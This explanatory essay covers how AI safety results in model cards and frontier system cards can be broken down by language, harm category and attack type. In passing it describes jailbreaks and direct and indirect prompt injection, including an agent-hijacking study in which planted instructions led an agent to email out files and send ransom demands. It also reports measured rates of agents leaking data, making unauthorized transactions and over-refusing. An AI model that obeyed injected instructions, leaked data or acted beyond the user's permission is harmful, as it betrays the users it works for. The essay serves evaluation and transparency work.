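# Breaking Down AI Safety Results: From Model Cards to Frontier System Cards

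## What a single safety score hides

A model card is a standard document, a page or two long, that describes who built a machine learning model, what they intend it for and how well it performed in their tests. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* and asked developers to report results separately for different groups of people and conditions of use. The companies that build the most capable AI systems now publish much longer documents, usually called system cards, that report safety and capability tests of a newly released system. People often call these model cards too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one language model, runs to more than 200 pages and covers many topics, including help with biological weapons, hacking ability and responses to harmful requests. OpenAI published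 its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two days later.

Developers write these cards themselves, and Anthropic ran most of the tests in its card itself. California requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report with each new release, and a system card or model card can meet that requirement, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

### The rates in a system card

Most safety results in a card are rates. Testers send the model a set of prompts, a judge decides whether each response was acceptable, and the developer reports the share that passed or failed. The judge may be a person, a simple text-matching program or another AI model.

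In the simplest test, the prompt is a direct request for something the model should decline. Other tests add an attacker, who may use a jailbreak or a prompt injection. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get help that the developer trained the model to refuse. One old trick is to tell the model to start its answer with "Sure, here's". A prompt injection is an attempt to override the model's instructions. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the developer's rules. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides commands in a web page, email or other material that the model reads while working for someone else.

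The usual measure for attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get the model to do what it should refuse. This rate depends partly on the model, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that it also depends on which prompts the testers chose, which judge they used and how they combined several tries into one result. For example, a prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. A team that counts any success among 392 tries will therefore report a far higher rate than a team that tries once, even with the same prompt and model.

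A model that refused every request would pass all of these tests but be useless, so developers also measure over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests.

Finally, a reader has to know whether a score describes the model alone or the model with its safeguards. Training teaches the model itself to refuse some requests, while safeguards are protections around the model, such as filters and system prompts (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message). OpenAI describes its approach as layered, with trained refusals first, then automated classifiers at the level of the whole system, then offline detection of abuse. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both run many of their safety tests with most of the safeguards off to see how the model behaves on its own, so the resulting rates can differ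 a good deal from what users of the finished product see. When Anthropic added the system prompt of its chat product, claude.ai, Fable 5.1's share of harmless responses to harmful requests rose from 94.67% to 99.53%, and its over-refusal rate rose from zero to 0.34%.

### An average and its weights

Each of these rates is an aggregate score, a single number that averages results over many different test conditions. A factor is anything along which results may vary, such as the language of the prompt, the kind of harm, the group of people affected, the type of attack, or the attacker's effort. A cell is one combination of factor values, such as requests about weapons written in Hindi. To disaggregate, or break down, a result is to report it separately for each value of a factor.

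*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a test set with 100 items, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every A item right and every B item wrong has an overall accuracy of 90%, which hides its complete failure on group B.

The general form is a weighted average. Suppose a test has m cells, that cell i holds nᵢ of the N prompts, and that the model fails on a share rᵢ of them. Then

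overall failure rate = (n₁/N) × r₁ + (n₂/N) × r₂ + … + (nₘ/N) × rₘ

The weight of cell i is nᵢ/N, its share of the prompts in the test. It doesn't account for how often real users send such prompts or how much damage a failure would do. Whoever assembles the test sets the weights, whether or not they realize it.

In a hypothetical test, a developer gives a model 1,000 harmful prompts, some in English and some in Hindi. Some are plain requests, and others are adversarial, meaning they include a jailbreak. A response counts as a failure if it gives the harmful help requested.

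| | Plain | Adversarial | Both types |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7 of 700 (1%) | 6 of 100 (6%) | 13 of 800 (1.6%) |
| Hindi | 6 of 150 (4%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 26 of 200 (13%) |
| Both languages | 13 of 850 (1.5%) | 26 of 150 (17.3%) | 39 of 1,000 (3.9%) |

The overall rate is 0.70 × 1% + 0.10 × 6% + 0.15 × 4% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%. Adversarial Hindi prompts make up 5% of the test but produce more than half of the failures.

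Changing the mix of test prompts changes the overall failure rate, even if the model and its failure rate in each of the four cells stay the same. With 250 prompts in each cell, the overall rate is 12.75%. With 940 plain English prompts and 20 in each of the other cells, it is 1.94%. All three figures are correct, but each depends on the mix of prompts, which a reader can't tell from the figure alone.

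OpenAI built its main set of harmful-request tests around conversations that its existing models were handling badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. In terms of the formula, OpenAI gave hard cells far more weight than they have in ordinary use. This is a sensible way to track progress, since a test full of easy prompts would soon stop distinguishing between models, but it makes the score a poor guide to how often users encounter failures.

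Counting prompts also ignores how bad each failure is. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post by staff of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed), demonstrates this most clearly. The staff attacked an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email and file storage, by planting malicious instructions in data that the agent would read. The model was a version of Claude from October 2024, so the rates are long out of date, but the point about averages still holds. Across five malicious tasks, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time. One task was to send an innocuous email to a stranger. Another was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom demand. The average counts a success at either task equally. The data theft succeeded less often than the average, though CAISI argues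 that its consequences still make it a serious risk. Downloading and running a malicious script had a high success rate and would also enable further attacks, which arguably makes it the worst result of the five.

In its summary of tests on Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, Anthropic (2026) put the chance that a prompt injection succeeds within 15 attempts at 7.1%. The same summary gives the rate for each kind of work: 0.2% for coding, 4.0% for tool use and 24.4% for tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen. If the 7.1% is a weighted average of those three rates, the screen tasks must carry between 15% and 29% of the weight. Because Anthropic published the separate rates, someone who wants the model only for screen work can use the relevant figure, 24.4%, instead of the 7.1%.

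### One factor at a time, or two

The Haiku figures are unitary results, which break the total down by one factor at a time. Intersectional results break it down by two or more factors at once. Each unitary result still averages over the other factors, so it can hide a bad result for one combination of factors, just as the overall score can.

In the invented example, the model fails on 40% of adversarial Hindi prompts, but neither the breakdown by language nor the breakdown by attack shows this. The failure rate by language is 1.6% for English and 13% for Hindi. By attack, it is 1.5% for plain prompts and 17.3% for adversarial ones. A reader with both breakdowns would rightly worry about Hindi and about jailbreaks, but might think the worst rate for any combination was about 17%.

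Could the reader work that out from the two breakdowns? Not quite. Suppose they know every total in the table's margins and also how many prompts each cell holds. Those totals fit a table in which adversarial Hindi has 13 failures out of 50, and they fit one in which it has 26. The true rate could be anything from 26% to 52%, and only the cell itself settles the matter. (Fifty prompts is also not many, so even the 40% would come with a wide confidence interval, the range of true rates that the data leave plausible.)

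A court has made the same error. Mitchell and colleagues recount a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women in hiring. The judges reasoned that the company could not have done so because it hired many women, as secretaries, and many Black people, as factory workers. But the secretaries were white women and the factory workers were Black men, so the separate figures for women and for Black people looked fine even though neither included Black women.

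A finer breakdown can still mislead if the prompts in a category don't fit its label. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published jailbreak study that had sorted 160 supposedly harmful prompts into 16 categories of ten. The study reported attack success above 80% for political activities on two OpenAI models, and presented this as striking because OpenAI's policy forbade such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten prompts clearly asked for something that broke the policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. The models may therefore have been answering questions they were free to answer, and the breakdown by category made poorly chosen prompts look like a weakness in the models.

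The judge can distort a comparison too. In another example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time, and a judge scores both with 80% accuracy. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. The same problem can affect comparisons within one test. If an AI judge mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones more often in Hindi than in English, some of the measured gap between the languages comes from the judge's errors. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking the judge's accuracy separately for each system and each jailbreak method, and the same reasoning supports checking it for each language.

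### Testing, recording and publishing by condition

A developer that tests a model in seven languages does not necessarily report a result for each one. Testing under many conditions means only that the test set contains prompts of each kind. To compute a rate for each combination of conditions, the testers must also label every result, recording for example that a prompt was in Korean, concerned weapons and contained no jailbreak. Even then, outsiders can see the rates only if the developer publishes them.

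For the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic drew harmful requests from 16 areas of its usage policy and put them to the model in seven languages, including Hindi and Korean, which makes 112 possible combinations of area and language. The main results table gives one overall rate for the model without a system prompt, the 94.67% above, and one for the model on claude.ai. If all 112 combinations had the same number of prompts, a model could fail every prompt in one of them and its overall rate would fall by less than one percentage point.

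Anthropic evidently recorded results by policy area that the table omits. The rate was almost two points lower than that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, and the company says most of the gap came from requests about illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. This explanation is more useful than an average alone, but it doesn't include the rates for those areas. Child safety has its own table, which reports 99.90% harmless responses on the same kind of test, again with all the languages pooled.

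Unlike the other two steps, recording can't easily be put off. A developer can publish a breakdown months later if the labels exist. Chouldechova and colleagues found that faults in a published attack success rate often can't be corrected afterwards unless the testers logged their data in very fine detail. They had to run new experiments for their own paper because the existing logs were not enough.

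Publishing a breakdown of results depends more on the developer's willingness. Barocas and colleagues observed in 2021 that few well-known breakdowns had come from the teams that built the systems, perhaps because developers did not usually disclose them. The researchers thought model cards might change this. If a card gives no result for Hindi, for example, an outsider still can't tell whether the developer never tested it, tested it without keeping the language labels, or has the result and left it out.

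## The model card proposal: results by group and condition

The model card proposal grew partly out of tests of face-analysis software. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the China-based company Face++, that label the face in a photo as male or female. None of the companies gave accuracy figures in their documentation for the existing public tests of this task.

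Buyers would have learned little about darker-skinned people from those tests anyway. About 80% of the people in one test, the US government benchmark IJB-A, had lighter skin, as did 86% of those in another, Adience. Buolamwini and Gebru built their own test from official photos of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because skin color varies widely across the six and many of their parliamentarians are women. A dermatologist supplied the final ratings of skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the other three as darker.

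Overall accuracy was 93.7% for Microsoft, 90.0% for Face++ and 87.9% for IBM. The error rates for the four combinations of gender and skin type were much further apart:

| | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
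| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Overall error rates depend on who is in the test. Darker-skinned women make up 21.3% of the parliamentarians but only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A. If Microsoft's product kept its error rate for each of the four groups on a test with IJB-A's mix of people, its overall error rate would be 2.2% instead of 6.3%. IBM's would fall from 12.1% to 5.1%.

A breakdown by skin type alone would also have wrongly suggested that Face++ had a problem with darker skin in general. Face++ got 16.5% of darker-skinned faces wrong, but nearly all of those errors were on women. Its error rate for darker-skinned men was 0.7%, the lowest of the four groups.

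The European photos tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the photos had comparable resolution and about a fifth of the members had lighter skin. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. The researchers were cautious about the cause, because darker skin might go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the companies' training data, and a breakdown by skin type can't separate these factors.

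Barocas and colleagues report that, according to follow-up work, all three companies addressed the disparities. One later announced that it would stop developing face-based AI, and another announced that it would not sell face recognition to US police departments.

### What the proposal asks for

Gebru also co-wrote the model card proposal, which Mitchell and colleagues presented at a conference in January 2019. Their card has nine sections, including intended use, training data and ethical considerations. Two sections contain the main breakdown of results. Under "Factors", the developer lists what might change the model's performance, and under "Quantitative Analyses", the developer reports how performance actually varied.

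Factors come in three kinds. *Groups* are people who share one or more characteristics, such as age, gender or skin type. *Instrumentation* is the equipment that captures the input. A face detector may work less well with some cameras or lenses than with others. *Environment* is the setting in which people use the model. Face detection is often less accurate in low light or humid air. Mitchell and colleagues mainly had in mind models that process images and text about people, but they expected developers to adapt the sections to other models. The language of a prompt and an attacker's method are conditions in much the same sense.

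The developer should then separate relevant factors from evaluation factors. Relevant factors are those that could foreseeably affect performance, and the card should explain how the developer identified them. Evaluation factors are those for which the card gives results. If the two lists differ, the developer should explain why. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of skin type, which is relevant to face detection, but a developer may be unable to report results for it because no suitable test set has skin-type labels.

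This is arguably the most useful question in the proposal, because it covers tests that nobody ran. If a properly completed card has no result for Hindi, a reader can at least see whether the developer considered Hindi relevant and what prevented the test.

The card should give results for each evaluation factor alone (unitary) and for combinations of factors (intersectional), with confidence intervals where possible. The intervals matter more in finer breakdowns because each result is based on less data. The developer should also justify the choice of metric, since different groups may care about different errors. For example, those who run a surveillance system may worry most about missing someone, while those under surveillance may worry most about false matches.

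The proposal also covers test data. If a model is meant for a workplace where the staff are fairly similar, Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing it once on people like the staff and once on people for whom it may work less well, such as children and the elderly. For sensitive categories such as race and gender, they recommend using labels that people chose for themselves or labels clearly marked as someone else's perception.

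All of this is advice, often qualified with "ideally" or "when possible", and Mitchell and colleagues proposed no penalty for leaving a section out. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness tests for generative models, describes subgroup reporting in model cards as merely "recommended" and proposes a "Fairness Card" that would require it.

### Precedents from outside computing

Mitchell and colleagues point out that other industries already reported results by group or condition. Makers of electronic components publish datasheets that show how a part performs under different test conditions. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration required clinical trial results to be broken down by groups such as age, race and gender. Drugs tested only on men had led to overdosing in women.

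Car safety had a similar history. Crash-test dummies with typical female characteristics arrived only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in real side impacts. Even more detailed reports of the earlier crash tests could not have revealed this, because the tests had left out the female body. The list of relevant factors in a model card is meant to catch this kind of omission, while the drug rule is closer to the card's results section.

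Mitchell and colleagues use the failed DeGraffenreid lawsuit against General Motors to argue for intersectional results. They take the example from Kimberlé Crenshaw, the legal scholar who pioneered the study of intersectionality. The error rates in Buolamwini and Gebru's study also support the argument.

A regulator required the breakdowns of drug results, whereas Mitchell and colleagues hoped that developers would volunteer theirs, partly because customers could use them to compare models.

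### The two example cards

Mitchell and colleagues filled in two cards to show how the format works. The first describes a model that researchers at Google and the University of Toronto built to detect smiles in photos, for uses such as drawing cartoon smiles on pictures or finding the happy moments in an album. They tested it on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photos, and broke the results down by gender, age group (young or old), and both together.

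The card gives four error rates, each with a 95% confidence interval. The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the model labels as smiling, and the false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it labels as not smiling. The false discovery rate is the share of "smiling" labels that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the share of "not smiling" labels that are wrong.

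The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for the other groups, so a "smiling" label on an older man was less trustworthy. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, meaning the model missed more of their smiles. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model might not suit a diverse audience and that more training photos of older men might help.

The choice of metric matters because the false discovery rate depends on how often people in a group smile as well as on how well the model detects smiles. Suppose a model wrongly labels 5% of unsmiling faces as smiling and correctly labels 90% of smiling faces in every group. If half the people in a group are smiling, about 5% of the model's "smiling" labels will be wrong. If only a quarter are smiling, about 14% will be wrong. A reader who saw only the false discovery rate might think the model was worse at detecting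 smiles in the second group, which is a good reason to report all four rates.

The smile card lists gender, age, race, skin type, camera type, lens type, lighting and humidity as relevant factors, but its evaluation factors are only gender and age, because no public set of smiling faces had labels for the rest. The card therefore has no results for instrumentation or environment, or for skin type, which had mattered so much in Buolamwini and Gebru's test. Its caveats mention race and skin type as known sources of unequal error and add that the gender labels allowed only male and female.

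The second card covers Perspective API's toxicity scorer, a tool from the Google unit Jigsaw that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. Its developers meant it to help human moderators, and the card rules out fully automated moderation. The groups in this card are the people a comment mentions, not the people who write or read it. Testers put identity terms such as "gay" into template sentences and checked how well the model distinguished toxic sentences from harmless ones for each term. They used templates because real comments that mention frequently attacked groups are disproportionately toxic, and a model trained on such comments can learn to treat a group's name as an insult.

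The card compares two versions of the scorer. Version 1 did badly on several terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", as some users had already found. By version 5, after work to reduce the bias, performance was much more even across terms. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that developers should update the card with each release, and suggested that a routine card might have revealed the problem earlier. They also warned that the templates cover only a small set of very specific comments. Similar results across terms are therefore weak evidence about real conversations.

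### Choices behind every breakdown

Barocas and colleagues count eleven choices that a developer following the proposal still has to make: the goal, who runs the evaluation, when, on which system or component, where, for which groups, how to handle other factors, with what data, with which metrics, how to analyze the results, and how much to publish. They were writing about groups of people and used face analysis as their running example, but most of these choices also come up when breaking down results by language or type of attack.

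An evaluation's goal determines how strict the rest of it has to be. A confirmatory evaluation tests a stated hypothesis and must account for everything else that could produce the same difference. An exploratory one looks for possible problems but can't establish whether they are real. Barocas and colleagues think most well-known breakdowns are best read as exploratory, because confirmatory ones are so hard to design.

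A test of face recognition by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) shows the difficulty. The systems failed to match two photos of the same person more often for Asian people than for Black or white people. But the time between the two photos also differed between the groups, and that may have caused the gap. Barocas and colleagues describe three ways to deal with such a factor:

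- Use test data that resembles real use. This shows the gaps that people will actually meet, but not what causes them.
- Hold the factor constant, for example by testing only in good light. This makes the comparison cleaner but can hide a real problem, since poor light harms face detection more for people with darker skin.
- Test across a range of values and report each combination. This gives the strongest evidence and needs the most data.

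The choice of which component to test can also hide failures. A system has to detect a face before it can identify it, so a test that uses only detected faces leaves out everyone the detector missed. A face scanner may also perform differently at an office door, with real employees, real lighting and a guard who can overrule it, than it does on a file of photos. Testing before release can prevent harm, but outsiders usually have to wait until a product is on sale, and then they can see only its inputs and outputs. Readers may still trust outsiders more than a company that is testing its own product.

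Choosing the groups is partly an ethical decision. Race and gender shape people's lives, but they are social categories, and assigning them from a photograph can be inaccurate and insulting. Skin type is easier to observe but isn't a direct measure of race. Evaluators also tend to study the same few groups. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI and found that 151 studied gender, 57 race or ethnicity and 39 age.

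The data can come from an existing test set, the web, the system's own use, or people recruited for the purpose. Recruiting is slow and expensive, but it lets evaluators ask people which groups they belong to, get their consent and pay them, and it is the best way to fill rare cells. However, it puts the burden of taking part on people who may already be at a disadvantage, and some may not want the evaluation to happen.

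The way a rate is written affects how readers interpret it. If a system fails for 1% of women and 10% of non-binary people, the gap is nine percentage points, but the system also fails ten times as often for the second group. NIST has warned that readers stop noticing differences between numbers close to 100%. Safety scores are often in that range. Claude Fable 5.1's system prompt raised its rate of harmless responses from 94.67% to 99.53%, which sounds modest. Written as a failure rate, the same result fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, a factor of about eleven.

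Finally, evaluators decide how much to release. The newsroom ProPublica published its data, code and methods when it examined a tool that predicts reoffending, and other researchers used them to challenge and refine its conclusions. Buolamwini and Gebru limited the use of their photos to non-commercial research to prevent misuse, so companies that wanted to check their own products had to build a similar set.

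### How far developers took it up

Developers adopted the name "model card" much faster than they adopted the proposed content. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, calls every model's description page a "model card", whatever it contains. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) reports that 60% of the site's 55,280 models had no card in July 2022. Of 378 cards the researchers read, 6.9% had a section on metrics and 0.3% had one on ethical considerations.

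Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, searched 32,111 cards from October 2022 and found an evaluation section in 15.4% of them. Only 26.9% of those sections discussed results, so roughly 4% of all cards did. These results tended to be averages over a whole test set, which the proposal had tried to move away from. Evaluation sections were more common among the hundred most downloaded models, appearing in 47% of their cards.

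Company cards were more complete, too. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) turned the proposal into 22 yes-or-no questions and applied them to 132 model documents from companies, Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. Thirty of the documents were not presented as model cards and were included for comparison. Company cards scored highest on half the questions. Across all the documents, 35% mentioned bias or ethics, but fewer than 10% included a concrete measurement to support what they said. One company wrote that it had tried to avoid bias by leaving demographic data out of the model, but reported no test of whether this had worked.

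More recent counts show that popular models now nearly always have a card, though it often lacks detail. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) found cards for 993 of the top 1,000 models on Hugging Face, but only 231 of the 926 cards in English had at least 1,000 words of description. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed 100 cards and found that about 60% mentioned bias and fairness, often superficially. It also found 947 different section names across those cards and the documents for five leading models, which makes it hard to compare models.

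The largest count is also the hardest to interpret. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran an automated tool over 97,940 Hugging Face models and found stated limitations for 16.7% and a safety-risk assessment for 9.8%. But the tool found no statement of intended use for any model, probably because of a fault in the tool. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports text on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. All these studies used different samples and definitions, so their percentages don't form a trend.

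These studies also mostly counted topics and sections, and a card can have a long section on bias without reporting any results by group. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to counting results by group. It examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and one of its seven categories was disparate performance, meaning unequal results for different groups of people. It found that developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial, and that their reporting on bias was declining. Outside evaluators covered bias and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. In interviews, developers said such disclosures got low priority unless they helped sell the product or satisfied a legal requirement.

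Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and downloads of those models rose moderately afterwards. Each card took about 40 minutes, so the effort of writing may not be the main obstacle. Reporting results by group takes far more work, because someone has to collect and label the test data first.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever makes it. They thought standards were unlikely, at least in the near term, to become strict enough to prevent misleading results, whether deliberate or not. They therefore wanted cards to be used alongside other checks, including outside audits and tests by people trying to make the model fail.

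## Results by kind of harm and by people affected

Mitchell and colleagues asked for results to be broken down mainly by group of people, but current system cards report safety results mostly by kind of harm. Each company bases its categories on its own rules for what the model may do. Anthropic's 16 policy areas include illegal substances, targeted violence and child safety. OpenAI's categories include extremism, hate, self-harm and sexual content involving minors.

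Two companies' results under the same label aren't necessarily comparable. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both test how their models handle eating disorders. One of OpenAI's tests covers teenage users and draws on some of its hardest real conversations, while Anthropic's main test uses single requests and isn't specific to teenagers. Each company also decides for itself what counts as a failure.

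The categories also change over time. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced its test of influence operations, such as networks of fake social media accounts, with a broader one. The new test has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, and it includes requests that look like ordinary office work, such as sorting posts or debugging code. It also counts partial help as harmful. The same model could therefore score worse on the new test than on the old one.

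OpenAI and Anthropic deal with this by running recent models on the current tests and reporting the results side by side. Comparing two models within a card is therefore much more reliable than comparing figures from two cards.

### A rate for each outcome

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, gives separate results by category for many of its safety tests. On the main set of harmful requests, Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in every category. OpenAI also names categories in which a new model did worse. For example, Astra scored lower on hateful requests that included images, though the drop was not statistically significant.

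One test shows especially well why it helps to report separate rates. OpenAI gave its models ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions in realistic office software, including email, web browsing and sales tools. It recorded whether they did something the user had not wanted. Every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the test with and without a "confirmation policy", instructions that tell the model when to stop and ask the user for approval, for example before it buys something. Users get the policy by default.

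The table gives the share of bad outcomes for Astra and for two older models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra.

| | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Terra, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 4.6% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.6% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
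| Unauthorized external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 6.6% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Security weakening | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Circumventing restrictions | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the policy, Astra's overall rate fell from 3.4% to 3.0%, and its rate of unauthorized transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. But its rate of data exfiltration (sending data somewhere it shouldn't go) rose from 4.3% to 4.5%. That rise may be noise, since it would mean only two more leaks in 1,000 runs. There is no sign that the policy reduced Astra's leaks, though a reader who saw only the overall rate would probably assume it had.

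The policy helped the older Sol much more, but also unevenly, cutting its unauthorized transactions by about four fifths and its leaks by just over a third. Transactions may have fallen further because a purchase gives the model an obvious moment to stop and ask, while a leak can happen during routine work.

The separate rates also change how the models compare. With the policy on, Astra's overall rate is about half of Terra's, but the two have almost the same rates of unauthorized transactions and leaks, arguably the most damaging of the common failures. Astra's lead must come largely from sending fewer unauthorized messages. On these figures, a company mainly worried about leaks has little reason to prefer Astra to Terra.

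Astra's overall rate with the policy is lower than its rates for transactions and for leaks. That would be impossible if every row covered the same runs, because any run with a leak would also count toward the overall rate. Each row must therefore cover only some of the tasks, presumably those that gave the model a chance to make that mistake. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks behind each row, so readers can't work out how much each row contributes to the overall rate.

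Leaks also stood out in a larger test of GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September. OpenAI took about 50,000 coding tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and simulated how the new model would have handled them. It found minor flags for bad behavior in 14.80% of tasks, down from 19.67% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Flags for ignoring instructions, deception and hiding uncertainty fell the most, but flags for exfiltration (leaking data) rose.

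### Severity and harmless requests

A category such as biology includes requests of very different seriousness. OpenAI splits its biology test into severe requests, dual-use requests, which could serve either legitimate research or a weapon, and benign ones. Rewritten as failure rates, the results are:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe response to a severe request | 5.7% | 0.2% |
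| Unsafe response to a dual-use request | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| Refusal of a benign request | 1.1% | 2.2% |

Astra's biggest improvement was on the severe requests, where failures matter most. OpenAI reports that Astra is generally less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests, but the last row shows that in biology it refused twice as many as GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI calls this a slight regression. The general result would mislead a biology teacher choosing between the two models.

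SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, found the same change when it ran its own biology requests on a version of each model with safeguards on. Astra answered 95.3% of the benign requests, down from 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2%.

That 82.9% is far below the 99.8% that OpenAI measured for severe requests, even though SecureBio tested with safeguards and OpenAI without them. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI allows some of the requests SecureBio counts as harmful. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it also noted that the answers it counted as non-refusals varied in risk. A refusal rate for "biology" should therefore be quoted with the source of the requests.

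Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attacks on AI models, made a similar split when it tested Fable 5.1's safeguards against hacking. Its attacker got useful information for two of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones. Reporting only the pooled success rate of 1% would omit the reassuring fact that both successes were in the less serious group.

The kinds of harm that a model refuses most reliably can differ from one model to the next. On a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the cybersecurity attacks and only 6% of those in the "high risk" biology category. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity attacks and 97.3% of the biology ones. Cybersecurity was the older model's best category and is Astra's worst. Attacker models wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, which explains why the older model's scores were low but not why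 it did so much worse on biology than on cybersecurity.

The same test covered OpenAI's two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Sol refused more attacks in four of the five categories, but Luna did better on cybersecurity, scoring 87.5% to Sol's 79.8%. An average would favor Sol, but a buyer worried about hacking might still want Luna. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

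### One rate for sixteen areas

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1's harmless-response rate across all 16 policy areas was 94.67%. The rate for Claude Opus 5 was 96.34%, and Anthropic attributes most of the gap to illegal substances.

The company's explanation allows a rough estimate of the problem's size. If each of the 16 areas had the same number of prompts, the overall gap of 1.67 percentage points means that the gaps in the individual areas add up to about 26.7 points. If illegal substances account for more than half of that, Fable 5.1 scored at least 13 points below Opus 5 in that area. The true figure would be smaller if the area had more than its share of the prompts, and Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts each area had. But a drop of anything like 13 points is much bigger than the "almost two percentage points" that a reader sees.

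A separate rate for illegal substances would have shown how large the drop was, but only Anthropic's written explanation shows that much of it involved advice meant to reduce harm. In one case Anthropic describes, the model declined to name a dose of a drug for injection but then gave specific advice on how to inject more safely. Many of the failing responses discouraged drug use and failed because of the practical detail they included. Anthropic grades this test strictly to see more kinds of possible failure. Some people who work in public health would probably consider a few of these answers good.

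Anthropic publishes separate figures for a few areas. The table shows results from tests run without a system prompt. The last two columns cover longer conversations in which another Claude model plays a user, following a persona and tactics that Anthropic's policy experts wrote.

| | Single requests, Fable 5.1 | Single requests, Opus 5 | Conversations, Fable 5.1 | Conversations, Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
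| All 16 policy areas | 94.67% | 96.34% | – | – |
| Child safety | 99.90% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.30% | 99.28% | 60% | 69% |
| Disordered eating | 95.69% | 96.89% | – | – |
| Election integrity (separate test) | 99.67% | 100% | 90% | 91% |

On single requests, Fable 5.1 did better than its overall rate in child safety, self-harm and disordered eating. If those are three of 16 equally large areas, it averaged 93.8% on the other 13. The areas with their own tables therefore make the model look somewhat better than it did overall, and there is no table for illegal substances, where it got noticeably worse. Anthropic doesn't appear to be hiding bad news, though, because it also published the 60% result for conversations about suicide and self-harm.

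That 60% is the most worrying number in the table, and the problem is hardly visible in the results for single requests. A conversation counts as a success only if the model behaves appropriately throughout, which is harder than giving one acceptable answer. The rate rose to 94% with the system prompt of Anthropic's chat product. Anthropic's experts found that the model tended to validate self-harm as a way of coping, by acknowledging that it can bring relief, and sometimes reinforced a user's fear of seeking help. It did so in responses that otherwise discouraged self-harm and pointed the user toward human support.

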